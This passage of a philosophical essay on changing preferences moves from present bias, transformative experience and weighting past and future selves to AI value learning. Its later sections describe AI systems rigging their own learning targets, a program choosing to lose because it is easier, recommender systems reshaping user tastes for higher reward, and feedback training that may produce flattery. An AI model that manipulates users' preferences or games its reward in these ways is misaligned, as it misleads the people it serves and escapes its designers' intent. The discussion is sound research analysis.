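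If the bottle kept improving at a similar rate for more years, she would still open it at once and lose even more. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) proves that in some problems a sophisticated agent collects an exponentially small fraction of the best possible reward. But such an agent never abandons a project halfway, as naive agents sometimes do.

Foresight can also lead a person to avoid information. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models a person who gathers information before making a decision, but whose tastes may shift in between. If she anticipates this, she may choose to learn nothing about a feature that her later self would weigh differently. Good's theorem about free information does not apply to someone whose tastes may change.

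The potential addict prefers brief use to never using, and would still prefer it after using. Yet the sophisticated strategy leaves him with never using. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that the potential addict should instead be resolute, which means adopting the plan he now likes best and carrying it out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains McClennen's proposal as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. Sophisticated choice is noncooperative, meaning that each self does the best it can given what the others will do.

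The same work considers psychological feasibility the main problem with resolute choice. A man with a craving may be unable to stop. Even if he can, it is hard to see what reason he has to do so. His earlier self has already cooperated by starting, so after using he has what he wanted and, by his new preferences, would gain nothing by stopping. David Gauthier suggested that people should stick only to plans that they will consider best throughout. This avoids the difficulty but doesn't help the addict, since he won't consider any plan best both before and after he uses.

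Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, objects that resolute choice binds people too tightly to their past. Someone who made a plan for her whole life at eighteen would have to follow it at sixty, however much her values had changed. He also suggests that we tend to side with the earlier self in cases of temptation because the change is brief and lasts only while the person is in a particular situation, such as sitting at a poker table. But a craving may last for decades, and few people would say that this gives it more authority. If we side with the potential addict's first preferences even then, we seem to be relying on a judgement about the craving itself.

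### The same forecast with different advice

Spohn argues that standard models leave out such judgements. These models describe a tree of choices and give each later self its own probabilities and utilities. In one of his examples, a person values one option at 1 and another at 0. She can commit to her favourite now or leave the matter open, in which case there is an even chance that she will want the other option when she chooses.

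Suppose that, late one evening, a glossy brochure makes someone want a €3,000 holiday. She can resolve now to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether she still wants it. Many people would mistrust the brochure and sleep on it. Now suppose she is about to walk down a street of hawkers whose goods she thinks are not worth even €5. She can decide in advance to ignore them, or listen and risk letting them persuade her. Here, committing in advance seems wiser.

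The two stories have the same tree and the same numbers. By her present preferences, committing is worth 1 and leaving the matter open is worth 0.5, so an expected utility calculation favours committing in both. The sophisticated and resolute strategies can't distinguish the stories either. Spohn suggests that the missing information is whether her later self will be in a better or a worse position to decide. In one story she will be calmer after a night's sleep, and in the other she will be under pressure in front of a hawker. He doesn't think which position is better has to be objective, since some people trust their rare moments of excitement more than their sober ones.

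Anaïs Cadilhac and colleagues replied in a 2015 paper, also called *Preference Change*, that the models need preferences about what kind of agent to be. Someone who wants not to be impulsive will sleep on the holiday decision and ignore the hawkers, which is the right advice in both stories. But she still has to work out which of her possible later selves would be acting on impulse, and this is much the same judgement that Spohn found missing.

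Spohn has a second pair of stories, about beliefs, which is less convincing. In one, a patient who may be ill can take a harmless test before deciding on a treatment. In the other, a traveller who doesn't know whether his train leaves early or late can write down both times or risk forgetting one of them. Spohn gives both stories the same numbers:

| | Ill, or early train | Healthy, or late train |
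|---|---|---|
| Have the treatment, or go early | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse the treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

Both men think the two columns equally likely, so the first row has an expected utility of 0 and the second −4. The test has a 50 per cent chance of giving the patient the right answer and otherwise tells him nothing, which raises his expected utility to 1. The traveller has a 50 per cent chance of forgetting one of the times and becoming sure of the other. Which time he forgets is unrelated to when the train leaves, so he is as likely to become sure of the wrong time as the right one, and his expected utility falls to −1. We can therefore distinguish the two cases with a model that includes how a change of belief is related to the facts. The holiday and the hawkers are harder to distinguish, because there is no similar way to represent whether a change of taste is related to anything.

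### Can one know the value of a life one has not lived?

All these strategies assume that a person can predict her later preferences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that she can't in some of life's most important choices. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Having a first child, going to war, or receiving a cochlear implant may be both.

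Suppose Leah is deciding whether to have a child. Paul's argument is roughly this:

1. Leah cannot know what being a parent would be like for her until she is one.
2. How good it would be for her depends largely on what it would be like.
3. So she cannot assign it a utility, even approximately.
4. So she cannot work out which option has the higher expected utility, and cannot choose rationally in the usual sense.

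The inference from the first two claims to the third is weak. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa pointed out in 2015 that someone can know how good or bad an experience is without knowing how it feels. People who have never had a kidney stone know to avoid one, because others have told them. Leah can ask parents who resemble her. She can also look at surveys, one of which found that about a fifth of parents regret becoming parents.

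Paul has two replies. The first is that statistics about parents in general are too coarse for Leah to predict from them how she would find parenthood. This is a fair warning, but it shows only that Leah will be uncertain, and decision theory is designed for choices under uncertainty. The second is that Leah would not be choosing authentically if she relied on other people's reports instead of imagining the life for herself. Even if that is right, it concerns how Leah ought to decide, not whether she can know what she needs to know.

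The philosophers Jonas Mathony and Michael Messerli looked for evidence about imagination, which they treated as affective forecasting, psychologists' term for predicting how happy or unhappy an event will make one. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* reports that Mathony and Messerli compared forecasts about transformative experiences with forecasts about ordinary ones and found that people were wrong about equally often. So transformative experiences don't seem especially hard to forecast. But people make many mistakes about ordinary experiences too, so the finding is not very reassuring about either kind. It also concerns levels of happiness, and Leah might predict how happy she would be without having any idea what she would be happy about.

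Leah may not need to know how parenthood would feel if her other considerations have enough weight. Kevin Reuter and Messerli proposed a model of such choices in 2018. To illustrate it, Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a person who gives a weight of 0.40 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to what the experience would be like. If her partner wants a child and the financial considerations are evenly balanced, each option gets half the weight for money, or 0.175. Having a child then scores at least 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575, even if parenthood would feel terrible, while remaining childless scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. This method works only when the known considerations clearly favor one option. Paul and two colleagues suspect that people who give a low weight to experience do so only because they find it hard to evaluate.

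Paul proposes that Leah ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like, whatever it turns out to be like. Strohmaier and Messerli object that answering this question doesn't require her to imagine being a parent, so by Paul's standard the choice isn't authentic either. Curiosity also seems an odd basis for the decision, since a woman might be very curious about parenthood and still have good reason to think she would be miserable.

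Pettigrew proposes instead that Leah should treat her future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. If three quarters of the parents who were once like her value family life at 10 and the rest value it at 6, she can expect to value it at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. These parents can tell her how much she is likely to value family life once she has it, but not whether to give that later opinion any weight now.

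### Giving each self a say

Leah now values family life at 4 and a career at 6. If she chooses family, she will come to value it at 9, and if she chooses a career, she will come to value that at 7. Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2020 that there is no puzzle here. He thinks Leah should maximise expected utility using her present utilities, and so choose the career, just as she should thwart a future self whose wants were the opposite of her own. This fits the view that rationality means finding ways to achieve the ends one has. But Leah will live with the result for forty years, and she will not have her present tastes during that time.

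A defender of Isaacs can reply that Leah may already care about being satisfied later. If so, the 4 and the 6 include that concern, and giving her future selves extra weight would count it twice. This is a good reply for people who care about their future selves in this way, but some people don't. A man who loves his work may despise the idle pensioner he expects to become, and save less to frustrate him.

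Pettigrew's proposal, which he set out in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is to treat a person as a group made up of her selves at different times. Whichever self has to decide should use a weighted average of the utilities of them all. For each option, she consults the future self who would exist if she chose it. If w is the weight of Leah's present self and we leave out her past selves, then

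value of family = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

value of career = 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w

Family scores higher when 9 − 5w is greater than 7 − w, that is, when w is less than one half.

| Weight of present self | Family | Career |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.75 | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.25 | 6.25 |

The weight we give a past self can change which option scores higher. Suppose that at twenty Leah valued family at 8 and a career at 3. If we give that past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3, family scores 5.9 and the career 6.0. If we move 0.05 from her present self to her past self, family scores 6.1 and the career 5.85.

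So nearly everything depends on the weights. Strohmaier and Messerli report that Pettigrew finds few strict requirements of rationality on them but thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. Leah owes something to past selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from. She may give less weight to distant selves with whom she will share few memories and beliefs. She may also give more weight to selves whose values are close to her present ones, since otherwise she might feel alienated from her own choice. A student who despises money, but studies business because he expects to care about money later, would have reason to feel alienated in this way.

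The last of these reasons can change the result. Leah's career-loving self would be more like her present self than her family-loving self would. If she gave both a weight of 0.6, family would win by 7.0 to 6.6, but if she gives the family-loving self only 0.4, the career wins by 6.6 to 6.0.

### Comparing the selves

Averaging makes sense only if Leah's 4 and her future self's 9 are on the same scale. Strotz had already seen this difficulty. He compared a person's successive selves to brothers who inherit an estate and take turns running it, each favouring some of the others. He concluded that economists could not say which self to satisfy, just as they could not say which brother to satisfy.

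Isaacs makes the objection precise. As with Clara's possible tastes, we could shift the scale for Leah's family-loving self, setting family at 7 and adjusting her other utilities to match, without changing that self's preferences. But family would then score 7 − 3w, which is less than the career's 7 − w whenever her present self has any weight.

The problem is worse if the weights vary between options. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two future selves, the career was ahead by 6.6 to 6.0. Adding 4 to both of Leah's present utilities doesn't change her present preferences, but it puts family ahead by 8.4 to 8.2.

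One possible reply is that Leah's selves probably agree about some things. If they would all find a toothache about equally bad and a good night's sleep about equally good, those two experiences could fix a common scale. People also seem to understand what a parent means when she says she has never cared about anything so much. Such comparisons may be good enough when one option is far ahead, but they are too rough when a change of 0.05 in the weights reverses the result, as it did for Leah.

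Strohmaier and Messerli add the objection that people remember badly how much they used to value things, so Leah may not know what her twenty-year-old self's utilities were. She could average over the pasts that seem possible to her, as she does over possible futures, but Pettigrew wants her to respect sacrifices that her past selves really made, and a sacrifice they only might have made creates no debt. Strohmaier and Messerli also worry that such reasons are moral. If the weights depend on debts to past selves, it is unclear how someone who believes in no moral facts could choose rationally.

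### Would a rule for choosing be enough?

If philosophers solved these problems and agreed on the weights, Leah could decide whether to have children without first settling whether the change in her preferences would be justified. One might then conclude that nobody needs a rule for changing preferences, only a rule for making decisions when preferences will change.

But a rule that ignores how a change comes about can give terrible advice. Suppose a pill would make Leah love counting blades of grass. She now values that life at 0 and would then value it at 20. If her present self has a weight of one half, the pill scores 10, well ahead of family and career at 6.5 each. Pettigrew could answer that the grass-counter's values are so far from Leah's that they deserve very little weight. A weight of 0.1 would lower the pill's score to 2. Yet Leah's values might move equally far through thirty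 years of experience and reflection, and a weight based only on distance would discount that wiser self as heavily. To treat the two cases differently, Leah needs a warrant rule to judge whether the pill or the thirty years gives her good reason to change.

A rule for choosing is also of little help when a change has already happened. The woman who lost all pleasure in sailing when her friend drowned did not foresee or choose that change. She might average her past and present utilities and find that she should keep the boat for another year, but she would still not know whether to try to recover her love of sailing or let it go.

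Even with a rule for when a change in preferences is warranted, one would still need a rule for choosing. Leah may be confident that she would have good reason to love her children if she had them, and equally good reason to love her work if she did not. Both changes would then be justified, and she would still have to choose between them.

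## What should an AI system learn when preferences change?

Leah can decide for herself how much her future tastes should count. But if she relies on an AI assistant to choose what she reads or plan her week, its designers have to decide part of this for her, because they must choose which of her preferences it should serve. What the assistant does may also affect what she comes to prefer.

### A fixed target

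Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want or value and act on it. Researchers turned to it because it is hard to write down everything a person cares about, and a system that pursues a simplified version often scores well by doing something people don't want. Usually, the person is assumed to have a reward function that the system can't observe, and the system uses Bayes' rule to learn about it from her choices. Clara learned about her own liking for opera in much the same way, but here the system is learning about someone else.

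The system also needs an assumption about how preferences show up in choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each choice depends on the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

Someone who values news at 5 and gossip at 3 will then choose news about 88 per cent of the time. The model treats her other choices as noise.

Suppose a system is sure that its user values news at 5, and thinks it equally likely that she values gossip at 3 or at 8. It offers her a choice between the two ten times, and she picks news the first five times and gossip the last five. A friend might guess that her tastes had changed. The system assumes that they can't, so it looks for the fixed reward function that best explains all ten choices. Those choices are about 68 times more probable if she values gossip at 3 than if she values it at 8, because someone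 who valued it at 8 would hardly ever pick news. The system therefore becomes more than 98 per cent confident that she prefers news, although she chose gossip the last five times. It has used Bayes' rule correctly, but its model has the wrong form, as the factory manager's did.

A designer could fix this by letting the hidden reward function change over time and having the system track it. Bayes' rule would still govern the system's beliefs about what the user wants at each moment, but it would not determine whether the system should follow, resist or cause a change in what she wants.

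### News and gossip

Suppose the system recommends one item a day for ten days. News is always worth 5 to the user. Gossip is worth 3 at first, but two days of it will permanently raise its value to 8, and the system can predict this.

| Ten days of | By her initial preferences | By the preferences she has each day | By her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gossip | 30 | 2 × 3 + 8 × 8 = 70 | 80 |

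A system that serves her initial preferences recommends news. This seems right when the other item is gossip, but the numbers would be the same if it were poetry and two days of poems would give her a lasting love of it. The system would still recommend news, because it treats whatever she wanted on the first day as permanent.

If the system adds up her satisfaction day by day, it recommends gossip, because two slightly disappointing days lead to eight very enjoyable ones. It changes her tastes only because the new ones will give it a higher score. Its advice depends on how far ahead it plans. Over three days, gossip would score 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 and news 15, so the system would recommend news and leave her tastes as they are.

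If the system serves her final preferences, it has even more reason to change her, because it then judges the first two days by tastes she acquires only afterwards. Gossip would win even over two days, by 16 to 10. Tom's cult would also rate highly by this standard.

### When the learner can steer its own lesson

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave a precise form to an already familiar danger, that a system might influence what it is supposed to learn. The paper considers systems that learn what to aim for while they are already acting. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever aim the parent names. Banking is the easier aim. A child who adopts it can get a reward of 10, while one who aims to be a doctor can get only 1.

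Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". If she wants the highest reward, she will ask her mother, even if doing so lowers her reward by 1 under both standards, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Under either standard, the same career without that loss would have been better. She accepts the loss to end up with the standard that is easier to meet.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this:

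- A learning process is **unriggable** if nothing the learner does can change the reward function it expects, on average, to end up with.
- A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the environment determine how probable each reward function is, so that the learner can only discover those facts.

An uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | history) = sum over environments of P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

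where R is a reward function and the history is everything the learner has done and observed. Its actions affect which evidence it gets, but they never affect P(R | environment). Armstrong and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating. It guarantees that the process is unriggable, for the same reason that Ruth could not expect a look at the restaurant to raise her confidence on average.

The reverse does not hold, because a process that can't be rigged can still be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then expects an even chance of each career whichever parent she asks, so she can't rig the result. But if her parents would disagree, her choice of parent determines the answer, so she can influence it. A chess example shows why this matters. A coin toss determines which colour a program plays and gives it the aim of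 winning with that colour. Before the toss, the program can choose to have its aim reversed. It will, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The chance that it will aim for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable, yet the program ends up trying to lose instead of win.

They also tested learners in a simulated grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and the two parents. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. A riggable learner went straight for the money without asking them. Until it asked, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it valued this choice at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for a step. Under the reward function for a doctor, it earned −0.1.

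Their remedy is to give the learner a target it can't affect. A system whose task is to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its task is instead to follow the instructions that would have been there had nobody switched it on. Similarly, a system gains nothing by giving its user a taste for gossip if it serves the tastes she would have developed without it.

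Somebody still has to choose the hypothetical situation. In the grid, the researchers made visiting the mother the default, so her answer counted as correct when the parents disagreed. Without the system, the news reader might have got her tastes from a tabloid. Armstrong and colleagues also think a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. That protects the user from the system but also makes the system harder for her to correct.

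### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Armstrong and colleagues asked how a system could learn its target without steering it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what the target should be if people's preferences really do change. They started from standard reinforcement learning, with its single fixed reward function, and added the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The system's score becomes

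sum over t of R_θ(what happens at time t)

and the designer has to decide which θ to use for each t. In some problems one course of action is best by every θ the person could reach, so the decision doesn't matter. Carroll and colleagues call the remaining problems normatively ambiguous.

They compared eight ways of deciding. The last column of the table applies each to the ten days of news or gossip, assuming that without the system the user would read the news and keep her present tastes.

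| Objective | Preferences that count | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Gossip |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Gossip |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | News |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | News |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | News |
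| Myopic reward | Today's, with no thought for tomorrow | News |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | News |

Most of this table may reassure someone who disapproves of gossip, but if we replace gossip with poetry, five of the eight objectives will never introduce her to a poem. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by telling different stories about a single mathematical model. The system's influence seems sinister in one story and welcome in another, so the mathematics may not be enough to determine the right objective. Similarly, Spohn's holidaymaker and his shopper among the hawkers had the same numbers but needed different advice.

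The cautious objectives can also fail. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns his preferences, and he later recovers. A system that serves his initial preferences will lead him back to conspiracy theories. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because while he believes the theories he will keep asking for more of them.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him and he succeeds, but he finds that he hates the life. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should still go on encouraging him. A myopic system can also do harm, because it will recommend a misleading headline that gets a click now even if the reader stops trusting the system later.

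Some existing systems are trained on objectives that resemble these. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they choose. This is closer to final reward, because people judge the answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since an answer can be chosen because it changed the reader's preferences.

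Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows the system to act only if every reward function the person has or could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy beats on some reward functions while at least matching it on the rest. ParetoUD rules out gossip because the user's current reward function rates it below doing nothing. But every possible future self can veto a policy, including the conspiracy theorist Bob might become, so doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

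Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to trade caution against usefulness. A system that acts only when nobody could object will often do nothing, while a more useful one requires somebody to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

### How much do people's answers move?

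Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how far moral preferences shift over a couple of weeks. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

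On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found a comparison hard, took more features into account or spent longer deciding.

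Noise alone would make people's answers less consistent on difficult choices, though. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose preferences never change has an 88 per cent chance of picking a patient she favours by 2 points, but only a 62 per cent chance of picking one she favours by half a point. The models that the researchers fitted to each person's answers in each session give better evidence of real change. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

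They then trained AI models to predict people's choices. They compared 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median with 147 people who were more stable on both measures. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everybody's answers, the gap was 5 points. Models of the unstable people also tended to get worse with time after training.

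Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they thought mattered most. Keswani and colleagues want a system to ignore changes that come from fatigue and follow those that come from reflection, which they call legitimate. But fatigue and reflection can produce exactly the same choices, so the researchers also recommend asking people for their reasons. Someone still has to decide which reasons make a change legitimate, and examples such as fatigue and reflection don't settle the cases in between.

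Nobody in that study was trying to change the participants' minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems did change people's minds. People who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model changed their views on policy. GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. Short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw and thereby shifted the emotions they expressed.

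These results concern opinions, beliefs and emotions, so they don't show that an AI system has changed anybody's basic preferences. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after hearing good counter-evidence may only be doing what Bayes' rule recommends. Her derived preferences will change too, and few people would object. But a system that can change what people believe can also mislead them, and if it is rewarded for satisfying them, it will be rewarded for misleading them whenever that makes them easier to satisfy.

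### Limiting the system's influence

Kanwal and Tran think designers should regulate how AI systems change people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. In their model the system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

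- Inner coherence: it should not set her layers of preference against one another beyond some limit.
- Reflective endorsement: she should not seriously regret the whole course of events when she looks back on it.
- Bounded influence: it should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

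Reflective endorsement uses the preferences she has at the end, so on its own it would approve of Tom's conversion, as approval afterwards did. Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases. It compares her expected preferences under the system with those she would have under some baseline, and limits both the difference at any one time and the total:

sum over t of distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline) ≤ B

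On eight of the ten days of gossip, the value she puts on gossip differs by 5 from what it would have been if the system had left her alone. These differences add up to 40, so a budget of 30 would forbid ten days of gossip. It would also forbid ten days of poetry.

Kanwal and Tran can avoid this result because they let the baseline vary. They suggest that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. If a good tutor would have given the user the same love of poetry, the distance is zero and the system may go ahead. This is sensible, but the distance would also be zero for a love of gossip if the comparison were with a tabloid editor. The constraint separates the two cases only after somebody has decided that tutors, not tabloid editors, set the standard.

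Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention, though useful against manipulation, is inadequate when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving that person alone preserves the harm. They conclude that alignment is underdetermined until someone says which changes count as improvements. Their framework is meant to make such decisions explicit. That would be useful, because critics could challenge a company's choice of baseline and budget if the company had to state them.

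Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero worry about the opposite problem, that assistants will hold people back. They model a population in which everybody has an assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for her assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, each step works like this:

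new M = M + λ × (V − M)

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

The assistant gradually updates its picture of the user, and it also pulls her towards that picture, which is always slightly out of date. Meanwhile her own experience pulls her towards E. If E moves at a steady speed v, then M trails V by v/λ, and she ends up behind E by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

The default settings are 0.1 for α and λ, 0.05 for w and 0.002 for v. With these settings, the user trails by 0.08, twice as far as she would without the assistant's pull. In simulations of 1,000 users, a stronger pull also made them slower to recover when circumstances changed suddenly.

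The users in this model rely on an assistant as long as it matches their values. If a user's values and the assistant are both out of date, they can still match, and then nothing prompts the user to rely on it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery makes it worse by hiding any mismatch. They propose that an assistant should influence its user less, and update faster, when her values fall far behind her circumstances.

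The formula makes any pull from the assistant look harmful because it assumes that the assistant only ever pulls people towards their past and that moving towards E always makes them better off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail. If a society is becoming less willing to protect human rights, people may be better off if their assistants keep them attached to their old values. Similarly, if everyone around the news reader takes up gossip, E may move towards gossip, and an assistant that kept recommending news would count as holding her back. The normative choice in this model is where to place E, and a real assistant could not directly measure how far its user was from E.

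### Roles and reasons

An assistant might not need to take its standard from the user's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant instead of following one person's preferences or human norms as a whole. On this view, human feedback already works somewhat like this, because people who compare a chatbot's answers usually apply standards such as harmlessness rather than report what they would like for themselves. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard, much as a driving examiner's decisions are evidence about good driving.

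This proposal deals well with the worst behaviour in the news example. A good librarian doesn't try to make readers easier to please, so a system that meets a similar standard would have no reason to do so. The standard also stays the same as the reader's tastes change.

But different roles permit different kinds of influence. We expect a literature teacher to change what her students enjoy, and we would object if a waiter tried. An AI assistant may fill both kinds of role in one afternoon, and people have not yet agreed on how a good one may influence its user's tastes. The ideal for a role can also be both clear and bad, as it was for the woman whose upbringing taught her that a good wife obeys her husband. So the proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replaces the question of which preferences to serve with the question of what a good assistant would do, which may be easier to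 answer but is just as normative.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems and the institutions that use them to represent people's reasons as well as their preferences. A preference ranking doesn't record why someone holds it, so a long evening of scrolling looks the same whether the person is enjoying it or can't stop. Models that use only rankings also tend to treat every change in preference as equally valid, so a society's rejection of slavery is represented as just a change in taste.

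Written principles such as "be helpful" contain reasons of a kind, but Edelman and colleagues think they leave too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, helping her might mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which give some structure to what can count as a value and how values support one another, but let people disagree about which values to hold.

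One way to add structure is to accept a new value only if it improves on an old one from the person's own point of view. The new value might correct an error or omission in the old one, or it might be more comprehensive than two values that conflict. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respect for the person she is talking to, which helps her see when each should come first.

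Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a warrant rule. Suppose the news reader says that she used to ignore how much she cares about other people's lives, and that gossip satisfies this interest. She has then named an omission that her new taste corrects. She would not have named one if she could say only that she keeps clicking.

Edelman and colleagues describe a working example, Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and others. In interviews with a language model, people describe what they would attend to in hard cases, such as choosing how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people who at first wanted to quote the Bible to her came to care whether she could talk to trusted people with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation.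 An algorithm searches the network of these judgements for the values that participants collectively consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won.

People can agree that a procedure, such as an election, is fair even if its results are unwise. Participants also judge wisdom by the values they already have, so those in a society that approved of slavery might well have built a network that placed obedience above freedom. A recruit to a cult can sincerely say that devotion supplies something his old life lacked. Deciding what counts as an error, an omission or a gain in wisdom, and who gets to judge, is a normative choice.

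Edelman and colleagues say they constrain only the form of values and leave the content open. But they also want their models to separate values from addictions and passing fads, which requires some view of what is worth caring about. They can defend that view with reasons, which a user can dispute. When someone asks for help with healthy living, for example, they would have an assistant find out whether she cares about energy and enjoyment or about her test results before planning her week.
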